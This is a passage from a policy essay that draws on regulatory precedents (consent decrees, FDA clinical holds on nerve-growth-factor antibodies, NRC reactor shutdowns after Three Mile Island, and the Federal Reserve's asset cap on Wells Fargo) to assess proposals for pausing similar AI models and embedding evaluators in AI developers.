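
Unlike the brands in the Bangladesh Accord, Caterpillar could act against a rival without bringing a case itself. It only had to pass on information, and the government paid for the lawsuit. It also had a motive, because it had paid penalties under its own decree. But a rival could do no more than that. When Caterpillar tried in 2002 to challenge the certificates of competing engines, Kennedy ruled that it had no right to, because it was not a party to its competitors' decrees. The government was also slow, and almost nine years passed between the tip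 and the appeal ruling.

Truck makers have since gone to court when they thought the EPA was too lenient with a rival. Daimler, Mack and Volvo challenged its decision to let Navistar sell engines that missed a later standard for a fee of up to $3,800 per engine. They won because the agency had not asked for public comment first, according to CCJ's *Court rules against EPA in Navistar engine case*.

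### Wall Street's analysts

Investment banks earn large fees by selling companies' new shares to the public. They also employ analysts who advise investors which shares to buy. During the boom in internet stocks around 2000, a bank with a candid analyst risked losing a company's business to a bank with a flattering one. Any bank that cleaned up its research alone would have lost fees, so it made sense to settle with all the banks together.

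The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators settled with ten firms in 2003, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel followed in 2004. Roland's *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (2025) puts the settlement at $875 million, the sum of the first ten firms' penalties and surrendered profits. The ten firms also agreed to spend $432.5 million on independent research for their customers and $80 million on educating investors.

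The court orders separated analysts from bankers. Bankers could no longer influence what analysts were paid or which companies they covered, and analysts could not help win banking business. When the two sides needed to talk, a lawyer or compliance officer generally had to be present. This rule was inconvenient but easy to check, because an unsupervised conversation broke it whatever was discussed.

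*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations before and after the reforms. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative. Analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it highly, but they were still reluctant to rate it poorly. Neutral and negative ratings became so common that they were less informative, and recommendations as a whole became less informative too. The reforms seem to have reduced the bias without making the advice more useful. New rules for the entire industry were introduced at about the same time, so the study cannot show how much of this was due to the settlement.

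In 2010 the firms and the SEC asked the court to relax the terms. The judge approved most of the changes but refused to let analysts and bankers talk more freely without a chaperone. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that the agency agreed on 5 December 2025 to end the remaining terms. The court has since approved, ending the restrictions.

Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, defended the decision in *Time to Move On*. He was answering Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, who thought that analysts could become corrupt again without the chaperones. Cook argues that a FINRA rule adopted in 2015 deals with the same conflicts and applies to more than 250 firms that the settlement never covered. The rule also requires barriers between the two sides, but it lets each firm decide when a chaperone is necessary.

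Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, but he has a good example. Analysts at several firms under the settlement, and one at a firm outside it, improperly sought business from the same planned share offering. FINRA punished them all under its general rules. According to Cook, no regulator has brought a case over biased research under the settlement. That may mean the firms obeyed it, or that regulators found their ordinary rules easier to use. Levitt's worry is still reasonable, because a firm that can decide when to send a chaperone is harder to catch.

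### Unproven accusations and ageing rules

The government did not have to prove wrongdoing in either case, although critics can say that this approach works only after a company has done something wrong and the damage is done. The engine makers denied the charges, and no court decided whether their software was illegal. The government needed an accusation serious enough to make a settlement attractive, and the power to cause trouble for a company that refused to settle.

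That condition is still hard to meet, because to bind all the main rivals the government needs a plausible case against each of them. It had one in 1998 only because nearly the whole industry had used similar software. If only one company breaks the law, a decree restrains that company and its competitors gain its customers. The suits now pending against AI companies could lead to decrees, but only a settlement that included every leading developer would remove the fear of being held back alone.

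Decrees also become outdated. The diesel decrees handled this well, at least for truck engines, because their early standard became the general one in January 2004, and Mercedes then had to meet it too. Later cases showed the limits of such a temporary restraint. Cummins has since agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices in other engines, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act, according to Local News Matters. Navistar agreed to pay $52 million for selling engines without valid certificates, according to the Department of Justice's *Navistar Inc. to Reduce 10,000 Tons of NOx Emissions*.

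The Wall Street settlement worked less well over time. General rules were supposed to replace its terms, but the firms had to ask a court to release them from any terms the new rules did not clearly replace, and they did not ask until ten years after FINRA adopted its rule. A clause that ended each restriction on a fixed date, unless the government showed it was still needed, would have avoided that delay.

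How hard it is to end or change a decree depends mainly on what the government wants. Two large manufacturers tried to delay the diesel deadline and failed because the EPA opposed it. The research settlement ended soon after the SEC consented. A judge has to approve any change and occasionally refuses, as one did in 2010. But a company that wants to get out of a decree will usually do better to wait for a friendlier administration than to argue that circumstances have changed.

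## Orders that stopped every similar product after one failure

The US government needed a plausible accusation against each diesel engine maker before it could bind them. A regulator whose permission every company needs can act without an accusation. If one company's product fails, the regulator can order rivals that have done nothing wrong to stop too, until somebody finds out whether their products have the same fault. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would treat AI developers this way after one model failed a test. American regulators have already done this to drug companies and nuclear reactor owners.

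### How the FDA stops a drug trial

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application describing the drug, the animal tests and the planned trial. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which the agency's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running.

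Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA has four main grounds for stopping an early trial:

1. The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
2. The doctors running it lack the necessary training and experience.
3. The brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete.
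4. The company has not supplied enough information for the FDA to judge the risk.

In later and larger trials, the FDA can also object to a design that clearly cannot answer the trial's question. The fourth ground is the most useful after a rival's drug has failed, because the other companies must supply evidence that their drugs are safe enough to test, and the FDA does not have to prove that those drugs are dangerous.

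A complete hold stops all the trials under an application, while a partial hold stops some of them or rules out a particular dose or group of patients. When the FDA suspends a running trial, doctors may not enrol anyone new, and they must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA allows treatment to continue for the patients' safety. The FDA can give the order by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days.

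To get a hold lifted, the company must answer every problem the FDA raised, in what FDA guidance calls a complete response. The FDA then has 30 days to reply. The hold can last longer than that, because the FDA can say no and the company may not resume until it says yes. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that drug companies and others objected to the criteria and procedures for holds when the agency first wrote them down. Congress nevertheless put the hold into statute in 1997, along with the agency's duty to answer in writing.

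The FDA has good information about what happens in trials, because companies must report unexpected serious reactions to a drug within 15 days, or 7 if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Companies also have little reason to defy a hold. An experimental drug earns nothing until the FDA lets the company sell it. Shipping the drug for an unauthorised trial would be illegal, and the company could hardly use the results to win approval. G in the incentive condition is therefore close to zero.

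### Joint damage in Pfizer's trials

Nerve growth factor is a protein that makes nerves more sensitive to pain after an injury. By 2010 several companies were testing antibodies that block it, hoping to treat arthritis and back pain without opioids. Pfizer was well ahead, with tanezumab already in the large trials that come just before an application for approval. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, was in mid-stage trials with fulranumab, as was Regeneron with REGN475, later named fasinumab. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* also lists an AstraZeneca antibody.

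In April 2010 the FDA noticed reports of patients whose joints had failed so badly that surgeons replaced them, according to FDA's *Background Materials* (2012). The patients were taking tanezumab for osteoarthritis, the gradual wearing out of joints, but doctors attributed the failures to bone death. No such reports came from patients on a placebo or a comparison drug. In several cases the failed joint was not the one under study. The FDA stopped Pfizer's osteoarthritis trials on 23 June and its back pain trials at about the same time.

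The FDA did not yet stop the rival drugs. It also let Pfizer keep studying some other painful conditions in people without osteoarthritis, because it thought only arthritic joints were at risk. On 2 December it cleared two such trials, one in diabetic nerve pain and one in a bladder disorder.

Later that month Janssen reported dead bone in the hip of a patient who was taking fulranumab for back pain and had no known osteoarthritis. One case could not prove that fulranumab caused the damage, but it undermined both reasons for a narrow hold, because it involved another company's drug and a patient whose joints were thought to be safe. On 23 December the FDA stopped the two trials it had cleared three weeks earlier (FDA 2021), and by the end of January it had put all three companies' drugs on hold. It made an exception for terminal cancer patients with severe pain from tumours in their bones,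 for whom the benefit might outweigh the risk.

### What made the drugs similar

The FDA defined the class by what the drugs did in the body. The three companies had developed different antibodies and were testing them for many conditions, but each antibody blocked nerve growth factor. That protein may also help to repair tissue and grow blood vessels, so the FDA suspected that blocking it damaged the joints. If so, a competitor's antibody would probably damage them too.

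A failure specific to one company's drug should not stop other companies' trials. In September 2008, the FDA imposed an earlier, partial hold on tanezumab because Pfizer had not supplied enough data on whether the drug stayed stable in storage. Pfizer sent the data, and the FDA lifted the hold after 40 days. Pfizer's storage data had no bearing on Janssen's drug, so there was no reason to stop Janssen's trials.

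Each company sent its reports about the damaged joints to the FDA, which could compare files that competitors never see, so the companies did not need to warn each other. The FDA then ordered each company separately to stop. Separate orders also avoid the antitrust problem of a contract between competitors to pause.

A company could not profit by staying out either. Anyone testing a drug of this type in the United States needed the FDA's permission, whether or not they belonged to a trade association or had signed an agreement. A company could in principle have run trials abroad without that permission, but few would develop a painkiller they might never sell in the world's largest drug market.

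### The vote of March 2012

During the hold, Pfizer and Janssen each appointed a committee of independent experts to review every joint replacement under rules written in advance. The companies sent their findings to the FDA in the summer of 2011. They accepted that the danger was real but concluded that it was unusually fast osteoarthritis rather than bone death. Pfizer's data also suggested that the damage was linked to taking tanezumab together with common anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen.

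FDA staff and an outside academic also reviewed the cases, so the agency did not rely on the companies' word alone. *BioCentury*, a trade publication, reported in *FDA to discuss anti-NGF safety in March* (2012) that the agency postponed a meeting of its arthritis advisers from September 2011 to the following March to allow more time for the new information. The 30-day deadline did little to speed up a decision that depended on old X-rays and surgical records.

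The FDA held a public meeting about the drugs, which was unusual because no company had yet asked it to approve them. All three companies proposed safeguards, including lower doses, X-rays before and during treatment, limits on other painkillers, and independent boards to review the results. Janssen suggested that one expert committee could judge joint damage for all the companies. This would have applied the same standard to everyone and pooled cases that were too rare to interpret separately.

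The advisers voted 21–0 that companies should keep developing the drugs for osteoarthritis, and 20–1 that companies should also study them in conditions with no proven painkiller, according to BioCentury's *Fulranumab regulatory update*. The advisers wanted patients to stay off anti-inflammatory drugs during the trials, but did not think the trials had to be limited to patients whose other treatments had failed.

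The FDA was stricter than its advisers. On 28 August 2012 it let Pfizer begin a new osteoarthritis trial, but only in patients for whom approved or standard treatments had failed, and at no more than 5 milligrams a dose. Before the hold, Pfizer had given many patients 10-milligram doses.

### A hold over nerves in animals

Pfizer had less than four months to use that permission. On 14 December 2012 the FDA stopped the trials again, after an antibody of this type caused changes in animals' sympathetic nervous system, which helps to control heart rate and blood pressure. Pfizer's *Tanezumab (PF-04383119) Osteoarthritis Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021) describes a partial hold on every programme that targeted nerve growth factor, whereas the FDA had begun the earlier hold with one company and added the others later.

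Pfizer agreed to run another study in monkeys. The FDA lifted the hold in July 2013, but told Pfizer 40 days later that this had been an error and the hold was still in force. Pfizer went on gathering data from animals and reanalysing its earlier trials. The FDA lifted the hold on 20 March 2015, after it had reviewed this work and Pfizer had added more checks on patients' nerves.

An animal study is a good trigger for a pause because it can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. But its results are easier to dispute than a failed hip implant, since animals may get higher doses than patients and may react differently. Pfizer needed more than two years to satisfy the FDA about a danger that had not been seen in its patients.

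### What happened to tanezumab

Pfizer restarted its large trials in 2015 with new safeguards. In December 2019 it applied for approval, by then only for a 2.5-milligram dose. In two placebo-controlled trials, about half the patients on that dose reported that their pain had fallen by at least half, compared with 36 percent on placebo. But the drug did not work significantly better than the cheap anti-inflammatory painkillers it was meant to improve on.

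Tanezumab was still linked to joint damage. For every 100 patients treated for a year, the FDA counted about 2.4 more serious joint problems on the 2.5-milligram dose than on anti-inflammatory drugs, with a margin of error from 1.0 to 3.8. On the 5-milligram dose, it counted 5.8 more than on anti-inflammatory drugs. The FDA had also been mistaken in its original belief that only arthritic joints were at risk. X-rays at the start had shown no sign of disease in 33 of the damaged joints, and 31 of those belonged to patients taking tanezumab.

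The new trials also tested the safeguards, with discouraging results. The FDA found nothing that predicted which patients would be harmed, and stopping the drug did not seem to prevent further damage once bone had begun to collapse. Pfizer proposed to X-ray every patient's hips and knees once a year. Pfizer and Eli Lilly's *Joint FDA Advisory Committee Votes on Application for Tanezumab* (2021) reports that FDA advisers voted 19–1 in March 2021 that Pfizer's plan would not ensure that the benefits outweighed the risks. The two companies, which had been developing the drug together, abandoned it that October.

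Among their rivals, Janssen had already dropped fulranumab, according to *Update on novel pharmacological therapies for osteoarthritis*, and Regeneron later abandoned fasinumab. *Role of imaging for eligibility and safety of a-NGF clinical trials*, published in 2023, notes that no drug that blocks nerve growth factor had won approval.

The FDA imposed one more hold in October 2016, stopping a Regeneron trial of fasinumab for back pain after a patient on a high dose developed joint disease. It did not stop Pfizer's trials of tanezumab again. By then both companies knew about the danger and were looking for it, so the FDA learned much less about tanezumab from another damaged joint than it had learned about fulranumab from the first ones.

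### The price of nearly five years

From June 2010 to March 2015, Pfizer had permission to run osteoarthritis trials for only about five months, including the 40 days that the FDA later called a mistake. Such a delay uses up part of the period when patents protect a drug from competition. A deal with Eli Lilly roughly indicates what resuming the trials was worth. In 2013 Lilly agreed to join the project and pay Pfizer $200 million up front, but Pfizer received the money only after the FDA lifted the hold.

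The FDA also lost evidence. Pfizer had enrolled 2,147 people in a study meant to follow them for two years on the drug, but because of the hold only 10 percent completed one year. In another long study, patients were supposed to receive seven doses, but only about 16 percent received all seven. A third had enrolled only one patient. In 2021 the FDA still did not know whether the risk to joints rose or levelled off after the first year of treatment. Pfizer could have designed its later trials to answer this, but a stop order can evidently interrupt the study that would show how dangerous a product is.

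For patients, the holds look worthwhile in hindsight. If a million Americans had taken the 2.5-milligram dose for a year instead of anti-inflammatory drugs, the FDA's estimate implies about 24,000 extra joint problems, though the number could range from 10,000 to 38,000. A million users is a reasonable assumption, since Pfizer estimated that 31 million American adults had symptomatic osteoarthritis. Even without the holds, the FDA might have rejected the drug, but it would have been judging higher doses while knowing less about the harm.

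The FDA could not have known any of this in 2010. If something else had caused the joint damage, the same orders would have kept a useful painkiller from patients for almost five years, and some of those patients would have taken opioids instead.

### Reactors like the one at Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox, one of three American makers of pressurised water reactors, supplied the reactor that partly melted at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. On 1 April the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a bulletin to the owners of the company's other reactors. *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979) described the accident and told them to check their own plants, because some of what had happened might apply to every Babcock & Wilcox reactor.

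Some people wanted the NRC to go much further. The day after the accident, a Pennsylvania campaign group asked it to suspend the licence of every pressurised water reactor in the country (Denton, 1979, *Suspension of All Operating Licenses*). That would have closed about 40 reactors. Time's *Nixing Nukes* reported that other critics wanted all nuclear plants shut, while their opponents pointed to most plants' good safety records and to the demand for electricity that summer.

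The NRC concentrated on Babcock & Wilcox reactors because their steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor, held relatively little water. When the pumps supplying that water stopped at Three Mile Island, the generators boiled dry in about two minutes. Operators of other makes of reactor had more time to react.

After the commissioners had discussed a shutdown for several days, the five utilities that owned the seven other reactors of this make gave in. They agreed at the end of April to shut the reactors down, or to keep them shut if they were already down for refuelling or maintenance. Duke Power, which had three at Oconee in South Carolina, planned to close them one after another instead of all at once. The NRC then confirmed each promise in an order, so a utility that restarted early would break the terms of its licence. A confirming order works much like a consent decree,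 but without a court. The utilities had some say over the timing, and the NRC avoided having to argue for the shutdown at a hearing first.

Before restarting, the utilities had to:

- make the backup water supply to the steam generators faster and more reliable, and write procedures for controlling it by hand;
- install a device to shut down the reactor automatically if the main water supply or the turbine failed;
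- analyse what would happen in a small leak, and give operators instructions for dealing with one;
- train operators on a simulator that reproduced the accident.

| Reactor | NRC order | NRC permission to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3, South Carolina | 7 May | 18 May |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, unit 1 | 17 May | 31 May |
| Rancho Seco, California | 7 May | 27 June |
| Crystal River 3, Florida | 16 May | 6 July |
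| Davis-Besse, Ohio | 16 May | 6 July |

The utilities got permission to restart between three and ten weeks after they agreed to stop. Rancho Seco shut down on 28 April and waited 60 days for the decision on its restart, which NRC's *Responds to 790401 ltr re TMI accident* records. The plant could generate about 900 megawatts, so if replacement electricity cost $25 more per megawatt-hour, the shutdown cost about $32 million, a substantial loss but one unlikely to ruin a utility.

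This pause was much easier to end than the hold on the painkillers because there was a short list of repairs. The utilities knew what to install, and the NRC could check whether they had. But the list could not cover everything. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost both its main and its backup water supply for several minutes, the kind of failure the 1979 repairs were meant to prevent. Operators restored the water before the core was damaged.

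### Five plants and one faulty calculation

On 13 March 1979, two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down (NRC 1979). The reactors came from three manufacturers and had little in common as machines, but one engineering firm, Stone & Webster, had used the same faulty method to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. The method let forces in opposite directions cancel out, though in a real earthquake they might not, so some pipe supports could have been too weak.

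Devanney, a critic of the NRC, estimates in the blog post *without regard to economic and social* that the shutdown cost the public at least $350 million. He argues that the plants could have kept running and had their supports strengthened at the next planned shutdown, because the defect mattered only in an extremely strong earthquake. The NRC's chairman had said that the agency did not try to calculate the cost because its responsibility was safety. Devanney's figure is a critic's estimate, but he is right that a regulator should want to know how much a shutdown would cost the public, even if it then decides to shut the plants.

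### How wide to draw the class

Alaga and Schuett propose stopping AI models that are "similar" to one that has failed, but they don't say how similar the models must be. Which models count as similar depends on why the first one failed. The accident at Three Mile Island had several causes, and each was a reason to stop a different group of reactors.

| What went wrong | Which reactors shared it | What the NRC did |
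|---|---|---|
| The steam generators boiled dry quickly | Those made by Babcock & Wilcox | Shut them until their owners had modified them |
| An instrument misled the operators about how much water was in the reactor | All pressurised water reactors | Sent instructions and tightened training, but let them run |
| The company had trained and managed its operators badly | The undamaged reactor next door | Kept it shut until October 1985 |

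Dozens of other plants also had a misleading instrument that the NRC would have missed if it had looked only at the steam generators. But shutting every plant with that instrument would have closed more than half of the country's reactors over a problem that better instructions could largely solve.

Suppose one product fails and ten others remain on the market. Three of them work in the same way as the failed product, and each has a 60 percent chance of sharing its fault. The other seven are less similar, and each has a 5 percent chance. Stopping a product costs $100 million, and a faulty one left in use does $1 billion of harm. Leaving one of the three most similar products in use does $600 million of harm on average, so a regulator should stop all three. For each of the other seven, the average harm is $50 million, half the cost of stopping it.

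But if those seven risks are independent, a regulator that draws the line in the right place still has about a 30 percent chance of leaving at least one faulty product in use. Stopping all seven would cost $700 million and prevent only $350 million in harm on average. If a reliable test costs $10 million per product, the regulator can check all seven for $70 million and stop only those that fail. The NRC did something like this in 1979 when it shut the reactors most similar to the one that failed and made the owners of the others check theirs.

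The estimates can also change quickly, as they did in December 2010 when Janssen reported a hip problem in one patient. The FDA could widen its hold within weeks because Janssen had to report the case and the agency had the power to act on it.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and a misleading instrument reading led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The same thing later happened at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and an operator noticed the valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers, but it still had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened, 18 months after the one at Davis-Besse.

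## A growth limit on one bank, and examiners inside it

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo, then the country's third-largest bank, from growing until it had repaired its management and controls. The Fed restricted only the offender, whereas the FDA and the NRC responded to one product's failure by stopping similar products from companies that had done nothing wrong.

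Wells Fargo had set a goal of selling eight products to every household, and employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The scandal became public in 2016, and others followed. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve explained that the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks, so serious problems did not reach the directors as they should have. The Federal Reserve made every director sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them by the end of the year.

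### How the cap worked

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) sets out the formula. At the end of each quarter, starting in June 2018, the bank's average assets over that quarter and the one before could not exceed what it had owned at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion:

(this quarter's assets + last quarter's assets) / 2 ≤ $1.95 trillion

If the bank averaged $1.97 trillion in assets in one quarter, it could comply by averaging $1.93 trillion in the next. Because each quarter's figure was an average, the bank could not comply by selling assets on the last day of a quarter and buying them back.

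The cap limited the bank's total size but did not prohibit any kind of business. Wells Fargo could go on taking deposits, making loans and launching products, as long as it shrank something else to compensate. In the first quarter of 2018 it cut deposits from other financial institutions by $15 billion, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*.

To have the cap lifted, the bank had to go through four steps:

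1. Within 60 days, it had to submit plans for a more effective board and better risk management.
2. The Federal Reserve had to accept the plans, and the bank had to carry them out.
3. Outside experts, whom the Federal Reserve could reject, had to review the improvements.
4. The Federal Reserve had to be satisfied with that review and confirm in writing that the bank had met all the conditions.

To end the rest of the order, the bank also needed a second outside review to check that the improvements had lasted. The Federal Reserve could therefore lift the most expensive restriction before that review and keep the others as a safeguard.

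### Eight months become seven years

The first outside review was due by 30 September 2018, and the bank's chief executive, Tim Sloan, hoped to satisfy the Federal Reserve by then. He later expected the cap to last into early 2019, and then past the end of that year, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* Sloan left in March 2019. The Federal Reserve had rejected the bank's first plan in late 2018 and was still waiting for a new one in August 2020, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020).

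An earlier restriction may have made people too optimistic. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in a crisis, and regulators barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units. The bank produced an acceptable plan within months. But a bank can rewrite a document much faster than change how more than 200,000 employees work. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025) describes a branch manager who looked into a complaint about an out-of-date balance and found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a closet. The bank had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps. It hired thousands of people to oversee risks, and an internal panel scored each repair from 1 to 100 and sent weak ones back.

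The wording of the order also caused delay. The bank and the Federal Reserve spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan. The cap stayed in place meanwhile, so only the bank had a financial reason to hurry.

The bank had submitted the outside review by late September 2024. After making its own assessment of the bank, the Federal Reserve removed the growth limit in its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*, dated 30 May 2025, and announced the decision on 3 June (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the cease and desist order on 5 March 2026, once the bank had completed the second review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

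Sheila Bair, a former head of the agency that insures bank deposits, told Levitt she hoped lifting the cap would not be "a political decision". The evidence for political favour is weak. Although the new administration wanted lighter regulation, the bank had finished one of the last major steps before the 2024 election, and the release followed the procedure in the order.

### An exception for emergency loans

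The cap became awkward for the government in April 2020, when Congress and the Treasury were relying on banks to deliver emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. Wells Fargo said it could arrange only $10 billion before it reached its limit, so the cap was about to hurt shops and restaurants that had nothing to do with the scandal.

On 8 April the Federal Reserve (2020) excluded loans under two emergency programmes from the cap for as long as those programmes lasted. In return, Wells Fargo had to hand over the benefits from the loans to the Treasury or to approved nonprofits that supported small businesses. The exception was well designed because it let the bank help customers without profiting from the exception itself. But it came late, and when the first $349 billion of the main programme ran out days later, the bank had arranged only about $120 million of loans.

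### What the cap cost

In February 2018 the bank predicted that the cap would reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). By August 2020 Bloomberg estimated the total lost profit at about $4 billion, InvestmentNews reported. Bloomberg based its estimate on what the bank would have earned if its assets had grown as fast as its competitors' and been as profitable. The lost profit was already about as much as the bank had paid to settle with the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and two other regulators.

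By February 2025 Bloomberg's estimate of the cost had risen to $36 billion, or about $5 billion a year. Bloomberg calculated the revenue the bank would have earned by growing in line with its main rivals, then applied the bank's own profit margins. The cost rose quickly partly because other banks' balance sheets grew during the pandemic and inflation raised the value of the assets the bank could not add. The cap mattered less at other times. More than five years after it began, the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said that weak deposits and loan demand meant the cap was "not a material limitation" for the moment, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

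These estimates have errors in both directions. They are too low because they leave out the billions the bank spent on repairs and the customers it may have lost for good. But they also assume that, without the growth limit, a bank in the middle of a scandal would have kept pace with its rivals. Some of the rivals' growth came from business that Wells Fargo had to turn away, so comparing the bank with them overstates its losses. The true cost could easily be $10 billion higher or lower, but even the low end of that range is far above the bank's own forecast.

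In the incentive condition, the cap made the penalty F grow for as long as the bank failed to fix the problem. A fine, once paid, gives a company no further reason to hurry. But a penalty deters only those who expect it, and when the Federal Reserve imposed this one, more stock analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them.

Bankers have since come to fear growth caps. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether her bank was under a secret cap. Her first answer was vague, and Citigroup's shares fell 5 percent before she denied that there was one. That month the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, capped TD Bank's US retail business at $434 billion after investigations into money laundering.

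### Where the growth went

Wells Fargo's assets barely changed between the end of 2017 and early 2025, while those of other large US banks grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Wells Fargo's deposits were $1.34 trillion in March 2025, about the same as six years earlier. Over those years, JPMorgan Chase's deposits grew by 56 percent and Bank of America's by 43 percent, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo*. An analyst at Wolfe Research estimated that Wells Fargo had missed out on $540 billion of deposits, which implies that its deposits would have grown by about 40 percent without the cap.

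Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, put the loss at 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits. That is about $400 billion of a total of roughly $18 trillion. He said in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025) that the bank had kept its household depositors and given up larger corporate deposits, many of which went to regional banks.

Customers moved their money to other banks, so the cap did little to slow American banking as a whole. The Federal Reserve could accept this because it wanted to reform one bank, and the growth of that bank's rivals made the punishment more severe. But a similar shift would be a serious problem for a cap on a single AI developer if the aim were to keep a dangerous activity from advancing anywhere.

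The cap was otherwise unusually easy to enforce. Wells Fargo already reported its assets every quarter, so p was close to 1, and the Federal Reserve could add further restrictions if progress was poor. The bank could not escape by leaving an association or letting a contract expire. Its executives flew to Washington to argue against the order and then signed it, giving up their rights to a hearing and to judicial review.

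The cap did no lasting damage either. By the end of 2025 the bank had $2.15 trillion in assets, 10 percent above the old limit, and in the final quarter it grew faster than any of the other seven largest US banks, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*. A frontier AI developer might find it harder to catch up after being held back for seven years, or even for one.

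### Examiners who work inside the bank

Amodei cited bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. The largest national banks have OCC examiners on their premises all year. Federal law lets these examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can show them privileged legal documents without losing the privilege, which removes one excuse for withholding them.

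The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own the banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes what the Fed's supervisors can do when they find a problem. They give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least worrying) to 5, much as INPO grades nuclear plants. The most common response to a particular fault is a "matter requiring attention", a confidential demand that the bank fix it by a set date. The bank proposes a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track its progress. If the bank is too slow, the supervisors can escalate to a public order, a fine, or limits on its growth, dividends and acquisitions.

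Unlike METR's evaluators at Anthropic, bank examiners keep most of what they find secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are being too lenient.

### Seven hundred complaints

The OCC had examiners at Wells Fargo throughout the years when employees were opening false accounts. The agency's 2017 review of its own record, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo*, is embarrassing to read.

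At a meeting on 13 January 2010, examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, the executive in charge of the branches, about the 700 whistleblower complaints that employees were gaming the bank's sales incentives. She replied that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged people to complain, and that the bank investigated the complaints. The reviewers found no sign that the examiners had asked for an analysis or looked for the cause.

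From at least early 2010, the examiners received the same internal reports as the bank's directors, which listed sales violations as the largest category of ethics complaints. That September they wrote that they were "aware of no assessment of the risks and controls" behind the goal of eight products per household. They planned to sample employees' incentive pay in 2011, but their managers cut the review from 66 days to 20 and limited it to the work of the bank's own auditors.

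The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the bank's sales practices in October 2013. In November examiners recorded that they had too few staff to fully assess whether the branches were treating customers fairly. The newspaper exposed the practices again in December, but in January 2014 the OCC told the bank that a "high-level review" had found nothing in its incentive scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. The examiners had not tested any of the employees' allegations, and they did not return to the subject for more than a year.

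The examiners did issue one relevant demand, in March 2010, when they told the bank to create a company-wide system for handling complaints. They did not address the demand to the board, and they postponed checking on it. In October 2013 they closed it, although the bank had not finished the work, and moved what remained into a broader demand about risk management. The complaints system was still not fixed in 2017, so a count of closed demands would have made the supervision look more effective than it was.

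*Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021), a report by the Treasury's inspector general, reached the same conclusion. The 2017 reviewers offered one excuse for the examiners, that the OCC had given them little guidance on sales incentives. But the examiners had access to the evidence and the power to act on it, and their main failure was not investigating.

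### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and failed in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review seven weeks later.

The Federal Reserve (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blamed the bank's directors and managers first. But it also found that the Fed's supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to get the weaknesses they found fixed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

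These supervisors had noticed more than the OCC's examiners had at Wells Fargo. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that they had identified clear mismanagement months before the collapse. They also had the power to restrict the bank, and the review's fourth finding helps explain why they hesitated. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that a shift in supervisory policy had impeded their work, partly by reducing standards. Examiners who expect little support from headquarters have good reason to send another letter and wait rather than restrict a bank.

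Embedding more evaluators would not fix that. The officials who decide on penalties may need a rule that forces the next step, such as an automatic growth limit when a serious finding stays open for six months.

### When the supervisors quit

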